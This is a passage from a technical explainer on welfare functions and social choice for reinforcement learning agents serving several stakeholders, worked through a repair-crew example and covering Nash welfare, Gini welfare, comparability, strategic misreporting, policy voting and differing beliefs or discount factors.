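Every function that meets the three axioms ranks one policy above another if the first has totals at least as high in every column and higher in at least one. No pair of policies here meets that condition, so all three remain possible choices. π₁ has the highest p-mean at p = 0.9, π₂ has the highest Nash welfare, and π₃ has the highest Gini welfare with weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

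### When utilities are all that matters

A welfare function takes only utilities as input. This is a substantial assumption, and the welfarism theorem gives conditions under which it follows from axioms. Hall and colleagues state the theorem for costs; the version here uses utilities.

Consider a rule that takes the utilities that all stakeholders assign to all possible outcomes and produces a ranking of the outcomes. The ranking must be complete (any two outcomes are comparable) and transitive (if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z). The rule must work for every possible set of utility functions. It also has to meet three axioms:

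- Pareto principle: if uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y) for every stakeholder i, then x ranks above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of x and y depends only on the stakeholders' utilities for x and y. If two sets of utility functions agree on both outcomes, so that uᵢ(x) = uᵢ′(x) and uᵢ(y) = uᵢ′(y) for every i, then they lead to the same ranking of x and y.
- Continuity: if x ranks at least as high as y for every member of a sequence of utility functions, it still does so for the functions that the sequence approaches.

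If there are at least three outcomes, there is then a continuous function W such that x ranks at least as high as y exactly when

W(u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)) ≥ W(u₁(y), …, uₙ(y))

Some plausible rules violate independence. Suppose a designer divides each district's repairs by the gap between its best and worst results, then adds the three quotients. The gaps are 16, 4 and 5, so π₂ scores 3.95 and π₃ scores 3.90. If π₁ had made 32 repairs in district 1 instead of 24, that district's gap would be 24, and π₃ would beat π₂ by 3.73 to 3.70, although neither policy had changed. As Hall and colleagues point out, someone could manipulate such a rule by altering an option that nobody intends to choose.

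A common refinement of the minimum violates continuity. Fan and colleagues describe egalitarian welfare as maximising the smallest utility, then breaking ties by the next smallest, and so on. This tie-breaking restores strict monotonicity, but it ranks (5 + ε, 5 + ε) above (5, 100) for every positive ε and below it when ε is 0. An agent that estimates utilities from noisy data could switch between these very different outcomes because of a tiny error.

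The theorem does not specify the form of W. It also leaves out anything that does not affect the utilities, such as how the decision was made. Hall and colleagues cite research showing that people's acceptance of an allocation depends on the procedure as well as the result. If the residents of district 3 mind that nobody consulted them, this affects W only if the designer includes it in their utilities.

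### Giving some stakeholders priority

The welfarism theorem does not require symmetry, so a designer may give some stakeholders more influence. Let stakeholder i have a positive share qᵢ, with the shares adding up to 1. The weighted p-mean is

( q₁u₁ᵖ + … + qₙuₙᵖ )^(1/p)

The weighted power mean equals the weighted sum at p = 1, and as p goes to 0 it becomes the product of the utilities raised to the powers q₁, …, qₙ. Hall and colleagues list legitimate grounds for unequal weights, including ownership, rights of access and the number of people each stakeholder represents. The weights don't affect the minimum, as long as all of them are positive.

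Generalised Gini welfare assigns weights to ranks, so giving particular stakeholders priority takes an extra step. Stakeholders are placed along a line of length 1, from worst-off to best-off, and each occupies a stretch as long as their priority share. The line is also divided into n equal parts, with w₁ spread evenly over the first part, w₂ over the second, and so on. A stakeholder's weight is the total amount on their stretch. If Q_k is the combined share of the k worst-off stakeholders, and Φ is the function that connects Φ(0) = 0 and the successive values Φ(k/n) = w₁ + … + w_k with straight segments, then the kth worst-off stakeholder has weight Φ(Q_k) − Φ(Q_(k−1)).

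Suppose district 1 has a share of 1/2, the others have 1/4 each, and the Gini weights are (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). District 3 is worst off under every policy and gets a weight of 3/8. District 2 gets 7/24, and district 1 gets 1/3, which is twice its weight under equal shares. The three policies now score 9.92, 8.58 and 7.63, so π₁ replaces π₂ as the best policy.

Shares can also remove the effect of splitting a district in two. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) uses shares to represent group sizes, so dividing a group into smaller groups with the same utility leaves welfare unchanged. In the crew's case, each district's utility would be its repairs per household, and its share would be its proportion of all households.

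### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The best-known defence of the sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns lotteries, which are choices whose results depend on chance, and has three assumptions:

- Each person ranks lotteries by their expected utility.
- Society also ranks lotteries by the expectation of some function W.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

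It follows that W is a weighted sum, c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ, plus a constant that has no effect on the ranking.

The reasoning is short if there are enough outcomes to choose from. A coin toss between outcomes with the utilities **u** and **v** gives person i an expected utility of (uᵢ + vᵢ)/2. Suppose that a further outcome gives everyone exactly this amount for certain. Everyone is then indifferent between the coin toss and the certain outcome, so society must be indifferent too:

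W( (**u** + **v**)/2 ) = ½W(**u**) + ½W(**v**)

The same argument works for other probabilities, and only a weighted sum plus a constant satisfies all the resulting equations. The product does not satisfy them, because a coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4) has an expected product of 0, while the certain outcome (2, 2), which gives each person the same expected utility as the coin toss, has a product of 4.

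In this example, an opponent who cares about equality in the actual result will prefer (2, 2) to a lottery that is certain to leave one person with nothing. They can reject either the assumption that society must be indifferent whenever each person is, or the assumption that society should rank lotteries by an expectation.

Someone can accept all three assumptions and still not add up repairs, because the utilities in the theorem describe each person's attitude to risk. A count of repairs qualifies as such a utility only if a district is indifferent between 8 certain repairs and a coin toss between none and 16. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights c₁, …, cₙ, and Hall and colleagues observe that comparisons between people enter through these weights. Symmetry makes the weights equal, but only once the designer has put everyone's utilities on a common scale.

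### The minimum and Gini welfare behind a veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls asked what kind of society people would choose if they did not know their own place in it. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) turns this into a game. The first player chooses a vector of utilities, and an opponent then decides whose place the first player will take. Since the opponent always picks the worst-off person, the first player does best by maximising the minimum utility.

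Robert Nozick objected that this is too cautious, and Cousins responds by restricting the opponent. Suppose the opponent must place the first player in one of the three districts at random, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and can choose only which district gets which probability. The opponent will give the worst-off district a probability of 1/2 and the best-off 1/6. The first player's expected utility is then generalised Gini welfare with these weights. If all three probabilities must be equal, the opponent has no choice and the expected utility is the average across the districts.

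The two functions also differ in how they treat transfers that lose some utility. With Gini weights of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), taking repairs from the best-off district is worthwhile if more than a third of them reach the worst-off, as long as the districts' ranking stays the same. Cousins notes that the minimum is the only function left if the axioms for Gini welfare are strengthened so that some transfer to a worse-off group is always beneficial, however inefficient it is. Few people would accept this without limit, since it would justify taking a thousand repairs from one district to provide a single repair in a worse-off one.

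### The axioms for the p-means

To arrive at the p-means, Cousins combines monotonicity, symmetry and continuity with two further axioms:

- Independence of unconcerned agents: stakeholders who get the same utility from two options do not affect how those options compare. Changing that shared utility from α to β leaves the ranking the same.
- Independence of common scale: if W(**u**) ≤ W(**v**), then W(α**u**) ≤ W(α**v**) for any α ≥ 0. Multiplying everyone's utility by the same number does not change the ranking.

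Gérard Debreu and William Gorman proved that such a W ranks vectors by a sum f(u₁) + … + f(uₙ), where f is the logarithm, a positive power, or a negative power with its sign reversed. Independence of unconcerned agents leads to the sum, in which the terms of unaffected stakeholders cancel out of any comparison. Independence of common scale limits f to logarithms and powers.

Two more axioms require that multiplying all utilities by α multiplies W by α, and that W equals 1 when every utility is 1. Together with the earlier axioms, these leave only the p-means. The transfer principle, in the weak form that allows W to stay the same after a transfer, then restricts p to at most 1.

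The derivation requires non-negative utilities, so costs, like those of the machine's owner, cannot be entered as negative numbers. For costs, Cousins derives a separate family, the malfare functions, which are p-means with p of at least 1. The designer minimises a malfare function.

Kim and colleagues describe the p-means as the only class that satisfies several key axioms, including monotonicity, symmetry and independence of scale. Generalised Gini welfare with positive weights also satisfies these three, so the claim depends on the axiom about unconcerned agents. Gini welfare violates that axiom, as the crew's policies show. District 2 gets 8 repairs under both π₂ and π₃, and with weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), π₃ scores higher, by 7.3 to 7.0. If district 2 got no repairs under either policy, π₂ would score higher, by 2.4 to 2.2.

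The reversal happens because district 3 is no longer the worst-off when district 2 gets nothing, so its extra repair has a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.7. Anyone who thinks that district 2 should have no influence on a choice that does not affect it will count this against Gini welfare, but those who believe that people's claims depend on how they compare with others may find it acceptable.

### Mandal and Gan's theorem for Nash welfare

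In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) argue that Nash welfare, a member of the p-mean family, is the only suitable welfare function. They apply their axioms to policies in a Markov decision process with a fixed horizon and one reward function per stakeholder. Three of the axioms are familiar. Strict Pareto optimality is monotonicity for value vectors, and anonymity is symmetry. Continuity requires that, if one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of the other two's occupancy measures has the same welfare as the middle policy.

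The remaining axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality. Take two policies, π and ρ, and a further pair, π′ and ρ′, which may come with different reward functions. If

Vᵢ(π)/Vᵢ(ρ) = Vᵢ′(π′)/Vᵢ′(ρ′) for every stakeholder i,

then π ranks at least as high as ρ exactly when π′ ranks at least as high as ρ′. Mandal and Gan prove that, with at least four actions in each state, any measure that meets all four axioms ranks policies by the product of their values.

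An example with two stakeholders shows why. Suppose two policies have utilities (4, 1) and (2, 2). Halving the first stakeholder's utilities gives (2, 1) and (1, 2) and does not change either stakeholder's ratio between the two policies. By anonymity, (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally good, so by the ratio axiom (4, 1) and (2, 2) are too. The product also ranks them equally, since both pairs multiply to 4.

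The product follows mainly from the ratio axiom. This axiom and one in the welfarism theorem are both called independence, but the ratio axiom is much stronger. The welfarism theorem's axiom applies when the utilities are the same in both comparisons, and every function of utilities satisfies it, whereas Mandal and Gan's version applies even when only the ratios are the same. Their version therefore assumes that multiplying one stakeholder's utilities by a constant should make no difference, which is the main property that sets the product apart.

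Mandal and Gan show that the minimum violates their axiom with an example like this one. Two policies give two stakeholders (4, 4) and (6, 3), so the first policy has the higher minimum. Multiplying the second stakeholder's rewards by 4 gives (4, 16) and (6, 12), so the second policy has the higher minimum. The product is higher for the second policy in both cases. Whether the reversal is a fault depends on what the numbers mean. If they are ratings on private scales, the factor of 4 may be meaningless and the ranking should not change. If they are numbers of repairs, the second stakeholder gets four times as many, and it is reasonable to give more attention to the first stakeholder.

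The table below compares the welfare functions when all utilities are positive. All of them satisfy symmetry and continuity. "Weakly" means that the function may score two outcomes equally where the axiom requires one to score higher.

| | Monotonicity | Transfer principle | Unconcerned agents | Equal ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | Weakly | Yes | No |
| Minimum | Weakly | Weakly | No | No |
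| Nash welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other p-means with finite p < 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gini, positive and strictly decreasing weights | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Nash welfare satisfies strict Pareto optimality only when all utilities are positive. Mandal and Gan state that it satisfies the axiom while allowing rewards of zero, but if anyone's utility is zero, the product is zero whatever the others receive. For example, (24, 4, 0) dominates (12, 3, 0), yet both products are 0. Mandal and Gan's uniqueness proof uses only strictly positive vectors, so the theorem is best read as applying only to those. Cousins avoids the problem by not requiring strict monotonicity when a utility is zero.

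In Mandal and Gan's setting, zeros are a problem only when some stakeholder gets nothing from any policy. Otherwise, mixing the occupancy measures of policies that benefit each stakeholder gives everyone a positive value. The policy with the largest product then also gives everyone a positive value, and no other policy can dominate it. But if district 3 is inaccessible, the product is 0 for every policy and can't be used to compare how policies treat the other two districts. The designer would have to leave district 3 out of the calculation.

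### What Nash welfare guarantees each stakeholder

Mandal and Gan also show that maximising the product gives every stakeholder at least 1/n of what they would get from the policy with the highest minimum, provided that this minimum is above zero. Let π* be the policy with the largest product and π any other policy. Mixing a small fraction ε of π's occupancy measure into that of π* changes stakeholder i's value by ε(Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(π*)). This cannot raise the sum of the logarithms, because π* already maximises it. Differentiating the sum with respect to ε gives

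Σᵢ (Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(π*)) / Vᵢ(π*) ≤ 0, and so Σᵢ Vᵢ(π)/Vᵢ(π*) ≤ n

None of the ratios is negative, so none of them can exceed n.

For the repair crew, the ratios of π₁ to π₂ are 2, 1/2 and 1/3, and those of π₃ to π₂ are 2/3, 1 and 7/6. Each set adds up to about 2.83, which is less than 3, so π₂ has the largest product even if the designer allows mixtures of the three policies. District 3 gets 6 repairs under π₂, well above its guarantee of one third of 7.

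The proof works for any π, including the policy that is best for stakeholder i alone. Nash welfare therefore gives each stakeholder at least 1/n of the most that any policy could give them, which is a stronger guarantee than the one Mandal and Gan state.

They also show that no factor larger than 1/n holds in general. Their example has one state and two actions. One action gives every stakeholder a small reward δ, and the other gives the first stakeholder almost nothing and everyone else 1. With three stakeholders and δ = 0.01, the policy with the highest minimum always takes the first action, so everyone gets 0.01 per step. The policy with the largest product takes the second action about two thirds of the time, which lowers the first stakeholder's reward to about 0.0034 per step and raises the others' to about 0.67. The guarantee weakens as the number of stakeholders grows, and is only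 1 per cent with 100 of them.

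## What the stakeholders' utilities must have in common

So far, the repair crew's three districts have all used the same measure, one point per completed repair. Suppose district 3 counts working street lamps instead, and each repair there restores ten. The value vectors become (24, 4, 20), (12, 8, 60) and (8, 8, 70). Their sums are 48, 80 and 86, so the utilitarian choice moves from π₁ to π₃, although each policy still completes the same repairs. The products all grow tenfold, so Nash welfare still selects π₂.

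Moving a starting point has the opposite effect. Suppose contractors complete ten repairs a month in each of districts 2 and 3, whatever the crew does, and the designer decides to count them. The vectors are now (24, 14, 12), (12, 18, 16) and (8, 18, 17). Every sum rises by 20, so the utilitarian ranking stays the same. The products become 4,032, 3,456 and 2,448, so the policy with the highest Nash welfare changes from π₂ to π₁.

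Both changes alter the choice under the minimum, which is π₃ in the original problem, a tie between π₂ and π₃ after the first change, and a tie between π₁ and π₂ after the second.

### Levels, units and zero points

Economists call this problem interpersonal comparability. Hall and colleagues ask which features of the numbers the designer trusts, and a change that preserves those features should not affect the decision. Levels are comparable if the designer can say whether district 3 is worse off than district 1. Units are comparable if the designer can say that one more point matters as much in district 3 as in district 1. A stakeholder's zero point is the result that counts as nothing for them.

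| Welfare function | Levels | Units | Zero points | Changes that never affect the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | No | Yes | No | Multiply everyone's utility by the same positive number; add a different constant for each stakeholder |
| Minimum | Yes | No | No | Apply the same increasing function to everyone's utility |
| Nash welfare | No | No | Yes | Multiply each stakeholder's utility by a different positive number |
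| Generalised Gini | Yes | Yes | No | Multiply everyone's utility by the same positive number; add the same constant for everyone |
| Other p-means with finite p | Yes | Yes | Yes | Multiply everyone's utility by the same positive number |

Replacing each district's number of repairs with its square root keeps all nine numbers in the same order, so the minimum still selects π₃. But the sums become 8.31, 8.74 and 8.30, so the utilitarian choice moves to π₂.

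Hall and colleagues also work in the other direction, combining each assumption about what the designer can compare with the axioms of the welfarism theorem to find which functions remain. If only units are comparable, W must be a weighted sum. If only levels are comparable, symmetry leaves the functions that return the utility at a fixed rank, such as that of the worst-off, median or best-off stakeholder. Of these, only the minimum satisfies even the weak form of the transfer principle, because a transfer can lower the median or highest utility.

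If levels and units are both comparable, W is the average plus a term that depends on how far each stakeholder is from the average. Generalised Gini welfare has this form. So does a simple mixture,

(1 − γ) · average + γ · minimum, with γ between 0 and 1.

For the crew, this mixture selects π₁ when γ is below ¼, π₂ when it is between ¼ and ½, and π₃ when it is above ½. Full comparability therefore permits more functions, and the designer still has to choose γ.

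In the remaining case, each district's utilities have their own unit and zero, and nothing relates one district's scale to another's. District 1 gets 12 repairs under π₂ and 8 under π₃, but rescaling and shifting can turn these into any two numbers as long as the first is larger. The only usable information is that district 1 prefers π₂. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem covers rules that use only this kind of information. With at least three outcomes, the only functions that meet the axioms always follow one fixed stakeholder's preferences, and symmetry rules those out too.

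Hall and colleagues avoid this by making the ranking depend on one fixed benchmark outcome that is worse for everyone than any available option. Each stakeholder's utility is then the gain over the benchmark, which supplies the zero points that Nash welfare needs, and W is the product of the gains. The other p-means also need a zero below every possible result, because they take only positive utilities. The choice of zero can change which policy wins. For example, with "no repairs at all" as the benchmark, the contractors' work counts and π₁ wins, but with "no crew" as the benchmark, that work is subtracted out and π₂ wins.

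When a grid cannot absorb all the solar power its customers generate, the operator has to curtail some of it. Hall and colleagues suggest minimising the total curtailed if each lost unit costs every producer the same, as it might for identical rooftop panels on one tariff. If the costs differ and are private, they suggest Nash welfare with full curtailment as the benchmark. They also recommend that the operator publish the comparability assumption with the rule, so that anyone who disagrees knows what to dispute.

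### Dividing by each stakeholder's range

A designer can rescale each stakeholder's utilities so that the worst available result is 0 and the best is 1. This removes arbitrary units and zeros, but it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, as in the earlier example of the crew's policies.

An example from Hall and colleagues, with costs in place of utilities, shows whom the violation favours. Two people face three options:

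| | Costs at first | Costs after z changes |
|---|---|---|
| x | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| y | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
| z | (3, 3) | (1, 8) |

At first, each person's costs span a range of 2. Dividing each cost by that person's range and adding the results gives a tie, with x and y both at 3. When only z changes, the ranges become 3 and 6. Option x then scores 2/3 + 4/6 = 4/3 and y scores 4/3 + 2/6 = 5/3, so x is better. The second person's range grew more, so their costs lost more weight, which favoured x, the option that suits the first person.

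In a Markov decision process, the range is taken over every possible policy. Giving the crew a new and useless action could therefore change the choice between two policies that never use it. Normalisation also treats all stakeholders as having equal stakes. A district whose repairs vary between 7 and 7.1 across all policies would have as much influence as one whose repairs vary between 2 and 24. If the designer already regards repair counts as comparable, normalising them discards useful information.

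### Gaining by exaggerating

When the designer learns the rewards by asking stakeholders for them, a stakeholder can use the first rescaling strategically. Suppose W is the sum and district 3 multiplies its reports by k. The policies then score 28 + 2k, 20 + 6k and 16 + 7k. District 3 gets two repairs if it reports honestly (k = 1), six if k is between 2 and 4, and seven if k is greater than 4. If district 1 then exaggerates by the same factor, π₁ scores highest again.

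A district can change which policy Nash welfare selects by shifting the zero point of its utilities, but not by multiplying them by a positive constant. For example, district 3 can claim that its first five repairs each month are worthless and report (0, 1, 2). The products are then 0, 96 and 128, so Nash welfare selects π₃ instead of π₂. If the policy is chosen by the minimum utility, district 1 gains by understating its repairs. When it reports a quarter of them, the minimums are 2, 3 and 2, and it gets π₂ instead of π₃.

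Counting the repairs directly would prevent such misreporting, but Hall and colleagues note that a measured quantity is only a proxy for utility. An allocation that is fair by the proxy can still be unfair when judged by what people care about.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem when an algorithm infers reward functions from comparisons of runs made by people, called labelers, who care about the resulting policy. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can do better by answering dishonestly, whatever the others report. In one of the paper's examples, option a gives two labelers a reward of ½ each, while option b gives the first ¾ and the second 0. Option a has the higher total under honest reports. If the first labeler triples their reported rewards, the totals become 2 for a and 2.25 for b, so that labeler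 gets b, the option they prefer.

The damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one strategic labeler reduces average welfare from nearly its maximum to nearly zero by claiming to care a great deal about a feature that affects nobody's utility.

They also prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare, where k is the number of labelers. They turn the method into a voting rule and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof rule either follows one fixed voter or chooses between two fixed options. Following one labeler gives low welfare when the others want the opposite, and choosing between two fixed options does so when both are nearly worthless. The bound is for the worst case, and following one labeler loses little welfare when labelers largely agree.

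Their own algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. It assumes that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features, estimates the weights, and takes the median across labelers for each feature. If three labelers give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3 and the median is 2. If the third labeler reports 60 instead of 6, the average rises to 21 but the median stays at 2. Because the estimates are uncertain, the algorithm chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across the medians consistent with the data. With d features and n comparisons per labeler, the most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover all the policies a lie might bring about.

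This guarantee depends on the strong assumption that policies can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The repair crew violates it if the features are repairs in each district, because time spent in one district is unavailable to the rest. The welfare guarantee also assumes that the median approaches the average as labelers are added. That would not happen in a large population divided equally between weights of 1, 2 and 6, where the median would stay at 2 and the average at 3.

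Later work suggests that people can manipulate the outcome mainly by misreporting how strong their preferences are. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers a limit in which labelers answer without randomness and can misreport which option they prefer but not how strongly. In that limit, standard learning from human feedback approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote. Unfortunately, a utilitarian needs to know how strong the preferences are.

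*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead adjusts each worker's weight over repeated rounds according to the accuracy of their feedback, and proves that workers do best by answering truthfully. The total shortfall after T rounds grows like √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. But accuracy requires a correct answer, and there may be none when districts want different things. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) still lists strategic annotators as an open problem. It suggests using aggregation rules that are harder to manipulate and asking questions that reveal more about how people differ.

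### Voting over policies

Another option is to use only each stakeholder's ranking of the policies, without comparing utilities between stakeholders. Alamdari and colleagues favour this approach because a person's behaviour does not reveal the scale of their rewards. Doubling someone's reward function, or adding a constant to it, leaves their best policy unchanged. An algorithm that infers rewards from behaviour therefore cannot tell these versions apart, but the version it uses may affect which policy has the highest sum of utilities.

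Ordinary voting rules need a list of candidates, but the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and there are infinitely many stochastic policies. Alamdari and colleagues therefore measure volume instead of counting policies. Every policy corresponds to a point in the polytope of occupancy measures, and a stakeholder's rank for a policy is the fraction of the polytope's volume that the stakeholder likes no better than that policy. This equals the probability that a point drawn uniformly at random from the polytope would be no better for them.

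Suppose the crew must leave one of the three districts without cover each night. A policy consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so the policies form a triangle. The equal mixture leaves each district uncovered a third of the time. For district 1, it is at least as good as any policy that leaves that district uncovered at least a third of the time. Those policies form a smaller triangle with sides ⅔ as long and 4/9 of the area, so the equal mixture has a rank of 4/9 for district 1, and likewise for the other two. Any other policy leaves some district uncovered more than a third of the time, so no policy has a higher rank for all three.

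Alamdari and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If ℓ is the number of states times the number of actions, some policy always has a rank of at least

((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1)

for everyone. This is 4/9 when ℓ = 3 and never falls below 1/e, or about 37 per cent. The policy at the polytope's centre of mass achieves it, because a flat cut through the centre of mass leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. (To show that no better guarantee exists, the paper uses people who each want one particular action. With three of them, the equal mixture has a rank of 5/9, so the example needs people who each want to avoid one action, as here.)

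Unlike the 1/n guarantee of Nash welfare, this guarantee does not weaken as stakeholders are added. It may still be weak, since beating 37 per cent of random policies means little if most of them are terrible. The centre of mass also ignores the stakeholders' preferences. The max-quantile rule therefore searches for the policy that maximises the lowest rank any stakeholder gives it.

Volume makes several other rules possible:

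| Rule | What it selects | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Max-quantile | The policy with the highest lowest rank | Polynomial time, given the volumes |
| Proportional veto core | A policy that no group can block | Polynomial time, given the volumes |
| α-approval | The policy to which most stakeholders give a rank of at least α | NP-hard for α above 7/8 |
| Plurality | The policy that is optimal for most stakeholders | NP-hard, even approximately |
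| Borda count | The policy with the highest sum of ranks | Unknown |

No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. In the proportional veto core, a group with 60 per cent of the stakeholders can veto about 60 per cent of the volume. The group blocks a policy if there is a set of policies, filling slightly more than the remaining 40 per cent, that every member prefers to it. To find an unblocked policy, the algorithm lets each of the n stakeholders in turn remove roughly 1/n of the volume, starting with the policies they like least.

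Plurality is hard to optimize because fully satisfying one stakeholder can rule out fully satisfying another. In the proof, each state belongs to two stakeholders who want different actions there. Finding the largest group that one policy can fully satisfy then amounts to finding the largest set of stakeholders in which no two share a state, which is a well-known hard problem. Alamdari and colleagues solve moderate cases with mixed-integer programming, which combines linear constraints with yes-or-no variables.

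Their experiments involve five warehouses, each normal, risky or in an incident. The agent can inspect one warehouse per step, and each person cares about particular warehouses. Each person also has a randomly chosen scale that affects how severe an incident is for them. The researchers sampled 500,000 policies to estimate the ranks. The table covers five people who each care about a different warehouse and ten people who each care about a random subset, with results averaged over ten instances. The scores use utilities normalised by each person's range. A lower Gini index means more equality, and higher Nash welfare is better.

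| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Minimum | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 90% approval | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The sum nearly ignored one person, and the minimum also produced unequal results. Max-quantile produced the most equal results in both settings, although Borda had slightly higher Nash welfare with ten people. The results clearly show that arbitrary personal scales can distort the sum and the minimum. It is less clear whether voting is the best remedy, because the comparison does not include a sum or minimum of normalised utilities, which would also have removed the personal scales.

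Volume is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on how the designer describes the actions. Suppose there is one state with two actions, A and B, and one person wants A while another wants B. The max-quantile policy chooses each action half the time. If the designer lists A twice under different names, the policies form a triangle, and the policies in three quarters of its area choose A under one name or the other more than half the time. The max-quantile policy now chooses A about 71 per cent of the time.

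Voting does not remove the incentive to lie either. Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that an impossibility result like Gibbard and Satterthwaite's also holds for their rules. They expect manipulation to be difficult if an algorithm infers rewards from behaviour, because a person would have to act as if they had a false reward function and predict how that would affect the volumes.

### Stakeholders with different beliefs

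An MOMDP has one transition function, so every stakeholder's utility is an expectation over the same probabilities. Real stakeholders may disagree about how the world works. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that when they do, a Pareto-optimal agent must change the weights it gives them as it makes observations.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Splitting the cake in half gives each 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. By their own beliefs, each expects 0.9 · 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

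To see why this happens in general, let P_A and E_A be probabilities and expectations under Alice's beliefs, and P_B and E_B those under Bob's. The agent can randomise between policies at the start, so the achievable pairs of expected utilities form a convex polygon. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises

w_A E_A[U_A] + w_B E_B[U_B]

for some weights w_A and w_B. Each expectation can be split according to what the agent observes. For Alice,

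E_A[U_A] = Σₒ P_A(o) · E_A[U_A | o]

and Bob's expectation splits in the same way. The agent can choose a different action a for each observation o, so it maximises the terms for each observation separately. Once it has seen o, it should choose the action with the highest value of

w_A P_A(o) · E_A[U_A | o, a] + w_B P_B(o) · E_B[U_B | o, a]

Alice's weight has changed from w_A to w_A P_A(o). With equal starting weights and a red cake, the new weights are 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice everything scores 13.5, splitting the cake scores 10, and giving Bob everything scores 1.5.

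Fixed weights cannot produce this policy. If Alice's share of the total weight is above ⅔, she always gets the cake. If it is below ⅓, Bob always does, and in between they split it. Critch and Russell also check the ties at ⅓ and ⅔ and find that every fixed-weight policy gives at least one person less than 27. Harsanyi's weighted sum is the special case in which both people have the same beliefs, so every observation changes their weights by the same factor.

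The shift accumulates over time. If Alice and Bob make independent predictions of this kind about a series of cakes, three red ones in a row multiply the ratio of their weights by 9³ = 729. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an equivalent description, in which the agent acts as if a coin toss, with probabilities w_A and w_B, had decided at the start whose model of the world was true and whose utility counted. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayesian updating, but here the update determines whose interests the agent serves.

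The result also applies to non-linear welfare functions, provided they take each person's own expected utility as input and always select a Pareto-optimal policy. In the cake example, both Nash welfare and the minimum are higher at (27, 27) than at (20, 20).

Whether the agent should settle such bets is open to dispute. Critch and Russell want jointly owned systems to be attractive enough that companies or nations share them instead of racing to build their own, and both owners would accept this policy. But the owners would accept it only because they disagree about how likely the cake is to be red. If the probability is actually 90 per cent, Alice's expected utility is 27 and Bob's is 3. A designer who knew this and cared about Bob would have good reason to split the cake.

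The theorem also assumes that each person knows the other's beliefs without changing their own. In practice, learning that someone is 90 per cent sure of the opposite would often be a reason to reconsider. Critch and Russell add that the parties must be willing to uphold the agreement after the bets are settled, when the loser has an obvious motive to leave.

### Stakeholders with different discount factors

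Discount factors also cause weights to shift, without any disagreement about facts. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* gives the example of a hotel that earns its two owners, Alice and Bob, 3 million dollars each per year. They can expand it once, at a cost of 1 million each in that year, after which it earns each of them 6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is ⅔ and Bob's is ⅓. Their discounted payoffs, in millions, depend on how long they wait:

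| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand the hotel at once, and Bob would never expand it. The sum of their utilities is highest if they wait exactly two years, even though the hotel is in the same state each year until they expand. Postponing the expansion from the first year to the second lowers Alice's utility by 0.67 and raises Bob's by 1.67, which is 2.5 times as much. Alice's discounted weight doubles relative to Bob's each year, so after two years it is more than 2.5 times his.

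The agent must therefore keep track of time. A deterministic policy that depends only on the state achieves a sum of at most 13.5. Expanding with a probability of ¼ each year raises the sum to 13.67. (The paper gives ¼ as the probability of not expanding, but 13.67 requires the reverse.) If the agent restarted its calculation each year, it would always conclude that it should wait another two years, and would never expand.

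Restricting the agent to policies that depend only on the state also makes the computation harder. The paper proves that deciding whether any such policy reaches a given level of welfare is NP-hard, whether or not the policy may randomise. The problem is NP-hard even with two stakeholders who receive identical rewards. One source of difficulty is that the agent must behave the same way each time it reaches a state, even if it gets there early in one run and late in another, when the stakeholders' relative weights are different.

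With a step counter, an optimal deterministic policy always exists, and the paper's algorithm finds it in three stages:

1. Find the best long-term policy for the most patient stakeholder, using the others' preferences to break ties in order of patience.
2. Find a step after which departing from this policy can never raise the sum.
3. Work backwards from that step to the start, choosing the best action for each state and time.

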